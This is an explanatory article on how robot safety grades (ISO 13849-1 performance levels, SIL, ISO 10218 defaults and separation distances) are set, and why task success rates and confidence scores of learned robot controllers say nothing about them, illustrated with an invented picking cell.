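# Confidence scores and safety levels for AI-controlled industrial robots: how thresholds are set and what they guarantee

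## Robot cells, learned controllers and the numbers attached to them

Industrial robots are programmable arms that weld, paint, assemble and move goods in workplaces closed to the public. For decades, people programmed each arm's movements in advance. Developers now also offer arms that run on a learned controller, a program trained on data to turn camera images and other sensor readings into movements. Sellers, buyers and safety engineers describe these robots with several numbers: the share of attempts that succeed, a score from a set of tests, an estimate of how likely the current movement is to work, and a grade for the function that stops the arm when somebody comes too close. These numbers are produced in different ways and describe different things, but people can easily mistake a good value of one for evidence about another.

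### The cell and the people near it

In ISO 10218-2, its standard for robot installations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable arm with three or more axes, together with its control and the means of programming it. Under the same standard, a robot system is the robot plus a tool, such as a gripper, and the sensors and equipment that the tool needs. A robot application also includes the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding machinery. A robot cell is a robot application with safeguards. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, these can be scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions instead of a fence. The cell therefore includes the robot with its tool, workpieces, fixtures, guards and sensors, and the space in which people can encounter the robot.

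These layers matter because the danger depends on the whole application, not just the arm, so the figures in an arm's catalogue entry cannot establish whether the cell around it is safe. ISO contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large but harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. The 2025 edition also avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be collaborative.

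The people allowed into the cell are working adults. ISO calls them all operators, whatever their job, and its standard covers their protection from integration and testing through to maintenance and repair. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, distinguishes between their jobs in its Technical Manual. An integrator combines the robot with its tools, sensors and safeguards, and the integrator's staff are often the first to come near the working application. A programmer may stand within the arm's reach and guide it with a hand-held control, with the arm moving at no more than 250 millimetres a second. An operator in the everyday sense loads, unloads and watches, and should have no exposure to the moving arm in automatic mode. OSHA says maintenance workers' tasks vary so much that it is difficult to specify their protection in detail, and some of those tasks require power to be on while a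 person is inside the cell.

A description of a robot's normal running leaves out much of the work in which operators get hurt. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents in Korea from 2009 to 2019 in which robots injured operators. About 46% happened during operation, in irregular jobs such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. Another 43% happened during maintenance, and 11% during installation and preparation. Crushing and trapping made up 52% of the cases and collisions 36%, and hands and fingers were injured most often. These counts come without hours of exposure, but maintenance presumably takes up far less of a robot's year than production does, so its 43% share suggests a high accident rate per hour.

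In one of OSHA's example accidents, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent its signal, the robot resumed its programmed path and the arm struck the worker. The sensor worked and the program ran as written, but the cell had no safeguard to keep the arm still while someone was in its way.

### Scripted and learned controllers

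A scripted controller runs a program of positions, speeds and conditions. OSHA describes the robot's movement as predictable as long as the workpiece and surroundings stay constant, though a complex program can contain movements so rare that they surprise people nearby. Intertek, a testing company that sells assurance services for robots with AI, says safety validation traditionally relied on predictable paths, a fixed operating envelope and clearly defined fault states.

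Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physical AI* that a learned controller, also called a policy, acquires its behaviour from demonstrations, simulated practice or feedback from real attempts. Training adjusts the controller's parameters. During work, the controller computes each movement from current sensor readings instead of following a path someone wrote in advance, so the robot's movements can vary even when the parameters stay fixed. A vision-language-action model is a large controller of this kind that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions.

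The robot works in a loop. The model converts readings from cameras and joint sensors into a target or a short run of movements, lower-level control turns these into motor commands, and new readings show what happened. In some systems the arm carries out one run of movements while the model computes the next, so some of its movements are based on an outdated image. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. It is impossible to tell from the record of the miss whether the estimate of the cup's position was stale, the grip was wrong for the object, or the movement came late.

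An engineer can check a scripted robot's path beforehand by reading the program, running it and measuring how close the arm comes to where a person stands. A learned controller may produce a path that nobody has seen before when the parts are heaped slightly differently or the light changes, so the engineer has to run it many times and count how often it succeeds. This is why success rates became so prominent. Under either kind of control, the arm has the same mass and reach and can crush a hand.

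### An illustrative cell and three claims about it

Suppose a robot arm with a learned controller picks parts out of a bin and places them in a fixture. It makes 500 picks an hour and works 4,000 hours a year, roughly two shifts every working day, for a total of two million picks a year. An operator changes the bins, reaching in through an opening fitted with a protective device, say a light curtain. Breaking the curtain's beams triggers a protective stop, which halts the hazardous movement. All the figures for this cell, including the scores and grades below, are invented for the example calculations.

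ISO 10218-2 takes the terms hazard, harm and risk from ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment for machines. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm means injury or damage to health. In this cell the hazards include the moving gripper, the gap between gripper and bin wall where a finger can get trapped, and a part that flies out of a poor grip. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so the risk from the gripper rises when the operator has an arm in the bin, even though the hazard stays the same.

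A safety function is a machine function whose failure can immediately increase risk. The protective stop is a safety function because, if it fails while the operator is reaching into the cell, nothing halts the arm. Picking is not a safety function as long as nobody relies on the controller to avoid people, because a gripper that misses a part does not in itself put anyone in more danger.

A brochure might make three claims about the cell, and all of them might be true.

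| Claim | What it is about | Where it comes from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% task success | The job: the share of picks that end with the part in the fixture | Counting attempts | What the arm touched on the way |
| Readiness score of 85 out of 100 | A weighted combination of test results, computed before deployment | Tests and weights that somebody chose | Which tests went badly |
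| Protective stop at PL d | The stopping function: its ability to work when needed | The design and analysis of the sensor, the logic and the parts that stop the drives | How well the arm picks, and any hazard that this stop does not cover |

PL stands for performance level, a grade from a (lowest) to e (highest) that engineers assign to a safety function under the standard ISO 13849-1. The grade applies to the stop function, so calling the machine "a PL d robot" would wrongly extend it to everything else in the cell.

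The numbers can change separately. If the developer retrains the controller and the success rate drops to 90%, the stop keeps its grade as long as its hardware, settings and stopping distance have not changed. If the buyer replaces the light curtain with a cheap motion detector, the stop may lose its grade even though the arm picks as well as before. Changing the weights used to calculate the readiness score can raise it from 85 to 91 with no change to the cell.

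### Task failure and harm

At 500 picks an hour, a success rate of 98% means ten failed picks an hour, or 40,000 a year. Usually, a failed pick means that the gripper comes up empty and the arm tries again. A person may or may not be hurt whether the pick succeeds or fails, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Nobody harmed | Somebody harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Part placed correctly | Safe success: the part reaches the fixture and the operator is elsewhere | Unsafe success: the part reaches the fixture, and on the way the arm strikes the operator's forearm |
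| Part not placed | Safe failure: the gripper misses the part in an empty cell | Unsafe failure: the gripper misses the part and traps the operator's hand against the bin |

The task success rate is the sum of the top row, and the share of attempts without injury is the sum of the left column. Neither total determines the other. If nobody is near the arm during a test, no injuries can appear in the right-hand column.

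Researchers have begun to measure task success and safety separately, though mostly in simulation and with damage to objects in place of injury to people. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 97 simulated tasks for *SafeStage* and ran four learned controllers on them. In one task, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle rests on the can. The controller moves the can, the bottle falls, and an ordinary test records a success because the can is on the plate. With plain instructions, the controllers reached the goal in about 34% of runs and did so without breaking the safety condition in about 10% of runs, so roughly 71% of the successes were unsafe. Adding a general request to work safely barely changed this. Describing the specific danger reduced safe successes to about 6% of runs, largely because the controllers completed fewer tasks.

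The 71% figure depends heavily on the study's design, since every task contains at least one direct but unsafe way to the goal. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested other controllers on household tasks and found that 6 to 21% of successful runs broke the safety specification. Neither figure can be applied to a picking cell, but both studies found successful runs that were unsafe, which a success rate alone would not have shown.

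A low violation count can be just as misleading. Some of the controllers that Peng and colleagues tested without further training looked safe in 78 to 83% of runs, but mainly because they often did nothing. In the runs where they handled the objects, they broke the specification 30 to 54% of the time.

Task success does have some bearing on safety. In *SafeManip* (2026), another benchmark that sorts runs into the same four groups, failed runs carried about 1.7 to 7 times as much risk as successful ones each time a safety-relevant situation arose, though the risk in successful runs was never zero. In a factory, failures also add risk indirectly because people enter the cell to deal with them, as the Korean accidents illustrate. If one in a hundred of the 40,000 failed picks left a jam that somebody had to clear by hand, people would enter the cell 400 more times a year, each time for the kind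 of irregular job in which many of those injuries happened. A better controller may well make the cell safer, but how much safer depends on what happens during those entries, which the success rate doesn't measure.

### Three meanings of "confidence"

Writers on learned controllers use the word "confidence" for three different things, all of which could appear in the paperwork for the same cell.

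The 85 out of 100 in the illustrative cell is a readiness score, which some authors call a confidence score. It describes one version of the controller and is computed before the robot starts operating. It is not a probability, so it does not mean that anything in the cell has an 85% chance of happening.

Runtime confidence is a number that software computes while the robot works to estimate how likely the current action is to succeed. One grasp might get 0.93 and the next 0.41, and the integrator might set the arm to try a different part whenever the value falls below some limit. The software can assign 0.93 to grasps that don't succeed 93 times in 100, so checking the estimate requires counting how often those grasps succeed.

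Statistical confidence describes how reliably a method draws correct conclusions from trials. If the arm succeeds in 980 of 1,000 test picks, an engineer may report with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 97%, provided that the picks were independent and the conditions stayed the same. The 95% means that if many engineers ran such tests and calculated a lower bound in the same way, at least 95 in 100 of those bounds would be at or below the true rate. It is not the chance that the next pick succeeds.

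Suppose the arm is about to place a part with a runtime confidence of 0.99, and the operator's forearm lies across its path. The confidence estimate may be accurate, because the part will reach the fixture. The engineer's bound on the success rate may also be sound, and this placement will count as a success. Whether the arm stops before it reaches the forearm depends on the light curtain and the circuits behind it, whose performance neither figure measures.

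## How a safety function is given a performance level

Engineers grade the light curtain and the circuits behind it under ISO 13849-1, the standard for the parts of a machine's control system that protect people. For each safety function, they work out a required performance level, which depends on how badly somebody could get hurt and how easily it could happen, and an achieved level, which depends on the function's parts and layout. A design passes only if the achieved level is at least as high as the required one.

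*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) explains the method for the 2015 edition of the standard. It is a guide written for the IFA, the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety. ISO published a fourth edition in 2023, mainly to add validation rules from the standard's second part.

### The required level

The designer must first specify what triggers the safety function, which movements it stops and where the person is. In the illustrative cell, tripping the light curtain must stop the arm before the gripper can reach the operator's hand. The designer then considers the hazard as if the machine lacked this function and answers three either-or questions about it, using a decision tree in ISO 13849-1 called the risk graph.

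The questions are how severe the injury would be, how much people are exposed to the hazard, and how likely they are to avoid it. An injury is slight if it would normally heal and serious if it would be permanent or fatal. Exposure is high if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than 5% of the machine's operating time there. Avoidance is possible if a person who notices the danger has a realistic chance of escaping it.

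| Injury and exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, low exposure | a | b |
| Slight injury, high exposure | b | c |
| Serious injury, low exposure | c | d |
| Serious injury, high exposure | d | e |

Suppose the operator changes a bin every half hour and spends one minute reaching through the opening. The gripper can crush a finger beyond repair, so the injury is serious. Two entries and two minutes of exposure an hour are both under the limits, so exposure is low. The arm moves too fast for the operator to dodge. Together, these three factors give a required level of PL d. If smaller bins had to be changed every ten minutes, exposure would be high and the required level for the same robot would rise to PL e.

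The task success rate can affect the required level in the same way. The cell has ten failed picks an hour. If more than one of them left a jam that took the operator a minute to clear through the same opening, total exposure would exceed three minutes an hour, a twentieth of the operating time, and the cell would need a PL e stop.

When judging whether a person could avoid a hazard, the designer may count only physical reasons why they could escape. Hauke and colleagues give the example of rollers that can't trap a hand while turning in their normal direction. A control system fault could reverse them and draw the hand in, so the normal direction doesn't count as a means of avoidance.

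The 2015 edition also allows the designer to lower the required level by one step, though never below PL a, if a hazardous event is unlikely. The evidence can be the accident history of comparable machines or the reliability of the non-safety controls. Hauke and colleagues are cautious about this, asking how a designer should judge components that nobody has used in practice and pointing out that software errors can also start a movement. The reduction would be hard to defend for the picking cell, where the arm moves through the bin all day and can hit a hand without any malfunction.

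The graph is coarse enough that changing a bin every 14 minutes instead of every 16 can raise the required performance level from d to e, which demands a failure rate up to ten times lower. Standards for particular kinds of machines can prescribe a level instead of leaving the decision to the designer, and the robot safety standards do this for several functions.

### The failure rates behind the letters

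Each level corresponds to a range of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to do its job when somebody needs it. If the curtain stops the arm for no reason, that is also a failure, but it only disrupts production. The rates are so small that they are easier to compare as failures per billion hours.

| PL | PFH, per hour | Dangerous failures per billion hours | Matching SIL |
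|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 3,000 to 10,000 | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 to 3,000 | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 | 3 |

At 4,000 hours a year, a PL d stop in the illustrative cell would fail dangerously once in 250 to 2,500 years on average. A thousand such cells would have up to four of these failures a year. A failure can lead to injury only when the operator next reaches in and relies on the stop, which in this cell happens within half an hour.

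A safety integrity level (SIL) is the grade used in IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems in any industry, and in IEC 62061, its counterpart for machinery. Both cover only electrical, electronic and programmable systems, while ISO 13849-1 also covers hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical parts. IEC 61508 includes a SIL 4, which machinery doesn't use. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) tried to merge the two machinery standards but gave up in October 2015. Members of both committees had already judged in joint guidance that the two methods can achieve comparable reductions in risk, so manufacturers often print a PL and a SIL side by side.

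### The achieved level

To work out the achieved level, the designer starts with the circuit's layout, which ISO 13849-1 sorts into five categories. In Category B, the signal passes through a single chain of sensor, logic and output, and one fault can disable the stop. Category 1 has the same layout but uses well-tried components, which have a good record in similar applications or meet principles that show they are suitable for safety work. Category 2 adds equipment that tests the chain at intervals. Categories 3 and 4 normally have two chains, called channels, so the stop still works after any single fault. A Category 4 circuit must also detect that fault by the next time somebody needs the stop or, if it can't, keep working when undetected faults accumulate.

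The designer then calculates the mean time to dangerous failure, abbreviated MTTFD, for each channel. The values for individual parts come from manufacturers' data sheets or, failing that, from databases and the typical figures in the standard. Any part in a channel can disable the whole channel, so the designer adds up their failure rates. For three parts with mean times of 150, 100 and 60 years, the calculation is

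1/150 + 1/100 + 1/60 = 1/30 per year,

and the channel has an MTTFD of 30 years. The standard classes that as high, yet it equals about 3,800 failures per billion hours, which is only good enough for PL b. Outside Category 4, designers may not claim more than 100 years for a channel, however good its parts. At that cap the rate is about 1,140 failures per billion hours, which falls in PL c. A single channel without tests therefore can't reach PL d under this method.

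Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the circuit's own tests detect. It counts as low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%. Detecting a fault helps only if the machine then reaches a safe state in time. In Category 2, the tests should run at least 100 times as often as the safety function is used. If an operator interrupts a light curtain twice an hour, the circuit should test itself at least every 18 seconds. Alternatively, it can test itself at each interruption, provided it can still stop the arm before it reaches the operator's hand.

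Two channels offer little protection if the same event disables both. Designers call this a common-cause failure, and overheating, contamination and electrical interference can produce one. Its frequency is difficult to calculate, so the standard uses a checklist worth 100 points. For example, keeping the signal paths physically apart earns 15 points, using different technologies in the two channels earns 20, and training the designers earns 5. Partly implemented measures earn no points, and a design in Category 2, 3 or 4 needs at least 65. The people who developed the simplified method equated 65 points with an assumption that 2% of a channel's dangerous failures also disable the other channel. For a channel with 3,800 dangerous failures per billion hours, about 76 would disable both channels. The 2% is a convention, since nobody has measured it in the particular circuit.

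With these four inputs, the designer can read the level from a bar chart in the standard. The chart comes from Markov models, which calculate how a system moves between working and failed states over time. Hauke and colleagues describe this simplified method as deliberately cautious in several of its estimates. Designers may use another recognised method instead.

### Why the rates along a chain add up

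The curtain, the logic and the robot's stopping circuit often come from different manufacturers, each of which supplies a PFH for its own part. The stop works only if all three parts work. Over a short period, the chance that at least one part fails is at most the sum of their individual chances, and close to that sum if failures are rare and independent, so the integrator adds the PFH values.

The robot maker Universal Robots lists its safety functions and safety inputs and outputs as PL d, Category 3, in the *Safety Functions Table* of its user manual. Each safety function has a PFH below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, or fewer than 180 dangerous failures per billion hours. The company tells integrators to add this value to the PFH values of any external devices. It says it updated its PFH values for flexibility in design and supply, so the published limit presumably leaves room for component changes.

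Suppose the illustrative cell uses this arm. The values for the curtain and the separate safety logic are assumptions.

| Link | Dangerous failures per billion hours |
|---|---|
| Light curtain | 20 |
| Safety logic | 10 |
| Robot's stop function, at the published limit | 180 |
| Whole chain | 210 |

At 210 failures per billion hours, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the chain is within the range for PL d. The robot accounts for most of the total, so a better curtain would make little difference, but a much worse one could drop the chain below PL d even if all three links were rated PL d individually. For example, if the buyer installed a detector with 900 failures per billion hours instead, the detector alone would still be within the PL d range, but the chain's total would rise to 1,090, which is PL c.

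Even with a perfect curtain and perfect logic, the calculated rate would be 180 failures per billion hours, above the limit of 100 for PL e. If small bins or frequent jams raised the required level to e, the integrator would have to reduce the operator's exposure, add another safeguard or use a different means of stopping the arm.

These calculations assume that each component's failure rate is constant throughout its period of use, which the standard normally takes to be 20 years. They therefore treat a relay in its nineteenth year as no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Hauke and colleagues acknowledge that heavily worn parts don't behave this way, but say that the standard compensates by using a cautious average value. They leave out early failures because components that often break when new are rare on the market.

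Because the rate is assumed constant, an MTTFD of 100 years doesn't mean that a channel will last 100 years. About 18% of such channels would fail dangerously within 20 years, as would 49% of those with an MTTFD of 30 years. The calculation doesn't cover what happens after the assumed period of use, so manufacturers set a replacement date. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety characteristics*, a data sheet for a component that cuts a motor's torque, requires replacement after 20 years.

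The same data sheet lists a PFH of zero, with the words "fault exclusion" beside it. Under ISO 13849-1, designers may leave out a fault that is technically so improbable that it hardly affects the result, as long as they can justify the omission. The zero therefore comes from an engineering argument, not from a long test in which the component never failed.

### Errors present from the start

A relay contact that welds shut after eight years is a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but records from many relays give a usable failure rate. A systematic failure has a cause in the specification, design, manufacture or use of the system, and it can recur until somebody removes that cause.

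Suppose a programming error makes the stop logic ignore the curtain for half a second whenever the operator changes the operating mode. Every copy of the program contains the error from its first day, and the stop fails whenever somebody reaches in during that half second. How often this happens depends on the operators' habits, so a failure rate measured at one factory could be badly wrong for another. A second channel running the same program would not help, because it would ignore the curtain at the same moment.

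In *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (2000), the safety consultant Felix Redmill argued that methods based on random failure rates can't establish software reliability. Software doesn't wear out, so all its faults are systematic, and testing it long enough to gain high confidence would be impractical. For example, the boundary between PL d and PL e is one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or about 1,100 years of continuous running.

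For this reason, ISO 13849-1 deals with systematic failures through requirements for how engineers develop and check the system. They have to specify the safety function before designing it, and Hauke and colleagues recommend that somebody outside the project check the specification. Engineers also have to document changes, test software modules separately and together, and prevent ordinary control software from overwriting safety signals. Other measures limit the damage when an error remains, the most familiar being a circuit designed so that a loss of power stops the machine. The requirements become stricter as the required performance level rises.

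In the half-second example, this approach lets a reviewer find the error by comparing the program with its specification, and the developer can then remove it from every copy. A failure rate would not reveal where the fault was. But following the rules doesn't prove that no such error remains. Redmill says that the choice of development methods for each SIL rests on value judgements, and that even following them carefully may not produce the intended failure rate. He cites Hamilton and Rees, who warn against concluding that a system has a certain SIL because its developers followed the process for that SIL.

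The PFH of a stop function that contains software therefore estimates only how often hardware will fail at random, on the assumption that the development work has dealt adequately with design errors. The standard doesn't add a figure for the design errors that remain.

The designer determines the performance level from component data, a circuit diagram, the common-cause checklist and records of development and validation, not from task trials. Validation includes testing whether the safety function meets its requirements, for instance by breaking the curtain's beams and observing the stop. The learned controller's record of successful picks does not affect the calculation as long as the controller has no part in a safety function. If the integrator relied on the controller to detect people or stop the arm, the function would be much harder to grade.

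### What a level belongs to

A performance level belongs to one safety function, so it depends on how the designer defines that function. Hauke and colleagues describe a machine in which opening a guard door stops five drives. If the designer includes all five, their PFH values add up and the total may be too high for the required level. If only two of the drives can injure someone at that door, the designer can include only those two in the safety function and treat stopping the others as ordinary machine control. The machine still does the same thing when the door opens, but the safety function has a lower PFH.

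The same hardware can also serve several functions with different required levels, which a single label for the whole machine hides. Universal Robots rates each of its safety functions PL d. Hyundai Robotics' *Safety performance* lists SIL 2, Category 3 and PL d for the collaborative robot. An integrator can't tell from that short table whether the level applies to a stop triggered by an external curtain, a limit on the arm's speed, or both.

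More than 25 years ago, Redmill objected to descriptions such as "a SIL 3 pump" because safety depends on the application, and a pump has no safety function until somebody installs it to perform one. He wrote that some suppliers claimed a SIL based only on a calculated failure rate, without showing that they had followed the required development process. He had also heard people say that two SIL 2 systems make a SIL 3 system. A British defence standard allowed certain combinations under strict conditions, but IEC 61508 had no such general rule.

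The label can be ambiguous even within IEC 61508, which has a separate scale for functions needed no more than once a year. On that scale, a SIL 2 function fails between one in 1,000 and one in 100 times it is needed. The operator of the illustrative cell breaks the light curtain thousands of times a year, so a stop that failed that often would leave the operator unprotected at least eight times a year. A buyer therefore needs to know which scale a SIL refers to.

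Later publications contain similar complaints. *New calculation requirements*, an article in the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, explains that a SIL applies to a complete safety system, although some suppliers use it to sell individual pieces of equipment. iESM's *Application Note 9*, part of a handbook on engineering safety management, repeats Redmill's warning in almost the same words.

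In *Safety integrity levels*, O'Sullivan calls the SIL label "a convenient shorthand" and gives the example of a programmable controller's processor rated SIL 3. He says the SIL represents the results of a complex analysis and is only one part of an approach that covers the system's whole life cycle. The same is true of a performance level. To achieve PL d, a design must have a PFH in the right range and also meet the requirements for architecture, common-cause failures, software and validation.

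This answers the objection that a level is only a failure rate. It also explains why component ratings are useful, since integrators need them to calculate the rating of a whole chain. But a label that omits the function and the conditions of use is still inadequate, because the reader can't reconstruct the analysis from the abbreviation. Redmill wanted suppliers who claim a SIL for a component to provide a small safety case with it, stating how rigorously they developed the component, who assessed that work and how independent the assessors were, what the tests found, and how the component has performed in use.

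## What the robot safety standards require of a cell

For industrial robots, ISO 10218 already settles many of the questions that a risk graph is used to answer. ISO revised this two-part standard in February 2025, fourteen years after the previous edition. It lists the safety functions that a robot and its cell need, with a performance level for each. It also covers the speeds, distances and forces that matter when people work close to a moving arm.

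### The robot maker's part and the integrator's part

Part 1 is for the company that makes the arm. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine (ISO, 2025), because an arm without a tool or a task can't yet do a job. The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has a similar category, "partly completed machinery", for an assembly that cannot perform a specific application by itself.

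Part 2 is for the integrator, who turns the arm into a working cell. In the illustrative cell, the arm's maker doesn't know that an operator will reach through an opening twice an hour, how far the light curtain will be from the gripper, or what the parts look like. The maker can measure how long the arm takes to stop and how far it travels while stopping, and Part 1 has a mandatory annex on those measurements. The integrator uses the results to decide where to put the curtain.

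A factory that buys an arm and builds the cell itself takes on the integrator's duties. Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the ISO working group and works for Universal Robots, writes in Machine Design that many such buyers wrongly assume Part 2 doesn't apply to them. The Machinery Regulation similarly treats a company as a manufacturer if it builds machinery for its own use.

ISO lists robot makers, integrators, safety bodies, employers, workers and service providers as the people the standard is for, but not developers of learned controllers. A learned controller presumably counts as a task program, and so as part of the robot application. That would make the integrator responsible for its effect on the cell's safety, even if another company trained it and the integrator can't inspect how it works.

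Part 1 of the standard excludes medical, military and underwater robots, consumer products, and service robots in places open to the public. ISO also excludes robots manufactured before the new edition came out, so an arm from 2024 doesn't have to meet that edition.

### A default level for each safety function

Under the 2011 edition, all safety-related control functions had to reach PL d with a Category 3 layout, in which no single fault can disable the function. ISO has largely dropped this rule, according to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by Matthias Umbreit of ISO's robotics committee. Part 2 now lists almost every conceivable safety function of a robot application and gives each a default level. Umbreit's extract from the list includes four of these functions.

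| Safety function | Who must provide it | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Every integrator | Stops all hazardous machine functions | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Every integrator | Stops the hazardous functions that the protective device is meant to control | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | Integrators whose cells meet certain conditions | Triggers a protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
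| Reduced speed | Every integrator | Holds the speed at or below a set limit of at most 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

The emergency stop has the lowest level of the four, presumably because it works only if somebody notices the danger and presses the button. The light curtain has to protect an operator who hasn't noticed the danger. In a cell that runs 4,000 hours a year, an emergency stop at the bottom of the PL c range would fail dangerously about once in 83 years, compared with once in 250 years for a protective stop at the bottom of PL d.

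The enabling function belongs to a switch that a person inside the cell has to keep holding. Letting go of it stops the arm.

The reduced speed entry limits movement to 250 millimetres a second and, through PL d, sets how reliably the safety function must enforce that limit. If a learned controller commands 400 millimetres a second while reduced speed is active, the safety function has to hold the arm below the limit or stop it. A controller that has never exceeded the limit in testing doesn't satisfy the requirement, because nothing prevents it from exceeding the limit later.

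Integrators can adopt the default level or carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment, following the instructions in Part 2. The assessment may justify a different level but requires more documentation. ISO's table of contents marks the annex on safety function performance as normative, which means that it contains requirements, although IBF Solutions calls the annex with the default levels "informative", a term for guidance. Given ISO's marking, an integrator who claims to follow the standard can't treat the defaults as suggestions.

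The default for the illustrative cell's protective stop is PL d, the same level that the risk graph gave for a bin change every half hour. If the bins are smaller and the operator changes them every ten minutes, the risk graph gives PL e, but the default is still PL d. ISO states that its requirements for a particular kind of machine take precedence over general standards such as ISO 13849-1 when the two differ. The integrator could therefore keep PL d and avoid the extra documentation needed to depart from the default. This would be a poor use of the default, because the frequent reaching is a known feature of this cell and the risk assessment that Part 2 requires in any case should identify it.

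Part 1 has also grown: Nelson Shea says that the 2011 edition required just a few safety functions and the new one requires more than 20, so every robot maker has gaps to fill. Careful readers could already infer many of these requirements from the old text. Part 1 now has separate clauses for functions such as limiting the stopping time, limiting the stopping distance and monitoring that a stationary arm stays still. It also has a "normal stop" for occasions such as the end of a shift, which should halt the machine without dropping its load. Umbreit says the normal stop should also discourage people from using the emergency stop as an off switch.

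With this many functions, a single label such as "PL d, Category 3" for a whole robot is even less informative than it was under the 2011 rule, which applied that level to every function.

### Robot classes

The 2011 edition applied the same requirements to a tabletop arm and to one that lifts car bodies. The new Part 1 divides industrial robots into two classes. Class I is for very weak robots that can reasonably be judged to pose no significant hazard. According to Umbreit, their safety functions usually need only PL b. Class II covers all others, which he expects to be the vast majority.

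A safety function at PL b is allowed 3 to 100 times as many dangerous failures as one at PL d, depending on where each lies in its range. This is defensible only if the arm can do little harm when its safety functions fail. ISO therefore bases the class on a physical test. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the new edition specifies how to determine the maximum force that a Class I robot's arm can exert. A record of gentle movement would not be enough, because an arm that has moved gently for a year might still press with its full force after a control error.

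The gripper in the illustrative cell can crush a finger beyond repair, so the cell needs a Class II robot. A Class I arm can still be dangerous if an integrator fits it with a blade or has it carry hot metal, so the class doesn't replace the risk assessment under Part 2.

### Keeping people and the arm apart

ISO published its first detailed rules for people working beside moving robots in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. It has now moved most of them into Part 2. The rules cover three ways of working. In hand-guided control, a person leads the arm by hand. Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how close people are, and the arm slows down or stops before anyone can reach it. Power and force limiting permits contact but limits how hard it can be.

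For speed and separation monitoring, Part 2 has a normative annex on the separation distance. This distance has to cover everything that can close the gap between person and arm from the moment a sensor could detect the person until the arm is still. Written as a sum, it is

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the arm and v_r the arm's speed towards the person. T_r is the reaction time of the sensor, logic and robot control, and T_s is the time the arm then takes to stop. B is the distance the arm travels while braking. C allows for a hand reaching ahead of the part of the body that the sensor detects. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

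Suppose the integrator of the illustrative cell adds a scanner near the floor so that people can walk up to the arm without a fence. The scanner detects legs, so the allowance for an outstretched hand has to be large. All values below are assumptions for this example.

| Term | Assumption | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach, v_h × (T_r + T_s) | 1.6 m/s for 0.1 + 0.3 seconds | 640 mm |
| Arm's movement before braking, v_r × T_r | 1.5 m/s for 0.1 seconds | 150 mm |
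| Braking distance, B | Steady braking from 1.5 m/s in 0.3 seconds | 225 mm |
| Reach ahead of the detected leg, C | An arm stretched forward | 850 mm |
| Error in the person's position, Z_d | Scanner accuracy | 100 mm |
| Error in the robot's position, Z_r | Accuracy of the joint sensors | 20 mm |
| Separation distance, S | | 1,985 mm |

The arm must begin stopping when the detected leg is about two metres away. If it moved at 250 millimetres a second and braked equally hard, it would stop in a twentieth of a second and the required distance would fall to about 1.24 metres. Most of that distance is the allowance for the outstretched hand, which slowing the arm doesn't reduce.

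Each additional tenth of a second of reaction time adds 310 millimetres to the required separation distance, because the person and the arm both keep moving at full speed. A detector that takes half a second longer would add about a metre and a half, even if it recognises people very accurately.

The integrator also has to base this calculation on the highest speed the learned controller can command, unless a safety function enforces a lower limit. If the controller normally moves the arm at 0.8 metres a second but can command 1.5, the distance has to allow for 1.5. It also has to allow for the longest stop, because the arm may take longer to brake when it is carrying a heavier part or is further extended. The functions in Part 1 that limit stopping time and stopping distance let the integrator rely on a fixed value instead of a measurement from a few typical movements.

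The light curtain at the bin opening needs a similar calculation. The integrator can leave out the arm's approach by measuring from the closest point to the curtain that the gripper can reach, including while it brakes. If a hand moves at two metres a second and the whole stop takes 0.4 seconds, the curtain must be at least 800 millimetres from that point, plus an allowance for how far fingers can pass between the beams before the curtain reacts. Many operators would struggle to reach a bin across that distance. The integrator could limit the arm's speed near the opening to shorten the stop, or have the arm wait on the far side of the cell during bin changes while a safety function checks that it stays still.

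These calculations do not include the performance level. A stop circuit that meets every requirement for PL d may still halt the arm too late if the curtain is installed 300 millimetres too close, and a correctly placed curtain is no help if the circuit fails. Part 2 therefore has separate clauses on the performance of safety functions and on minimum distances.

### Limiting the force of contact

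Power and force limiting is based on the assumption that the robot arm may touch someone, such as a person who absent-mindedly reaches into its work area. ISO distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the arm clamps a body part that can't move away, such as a hand between the gripper and the bin wall. In transient contact, the arm pushes a body part that is free to move, as when it bumps someone's upper arm.

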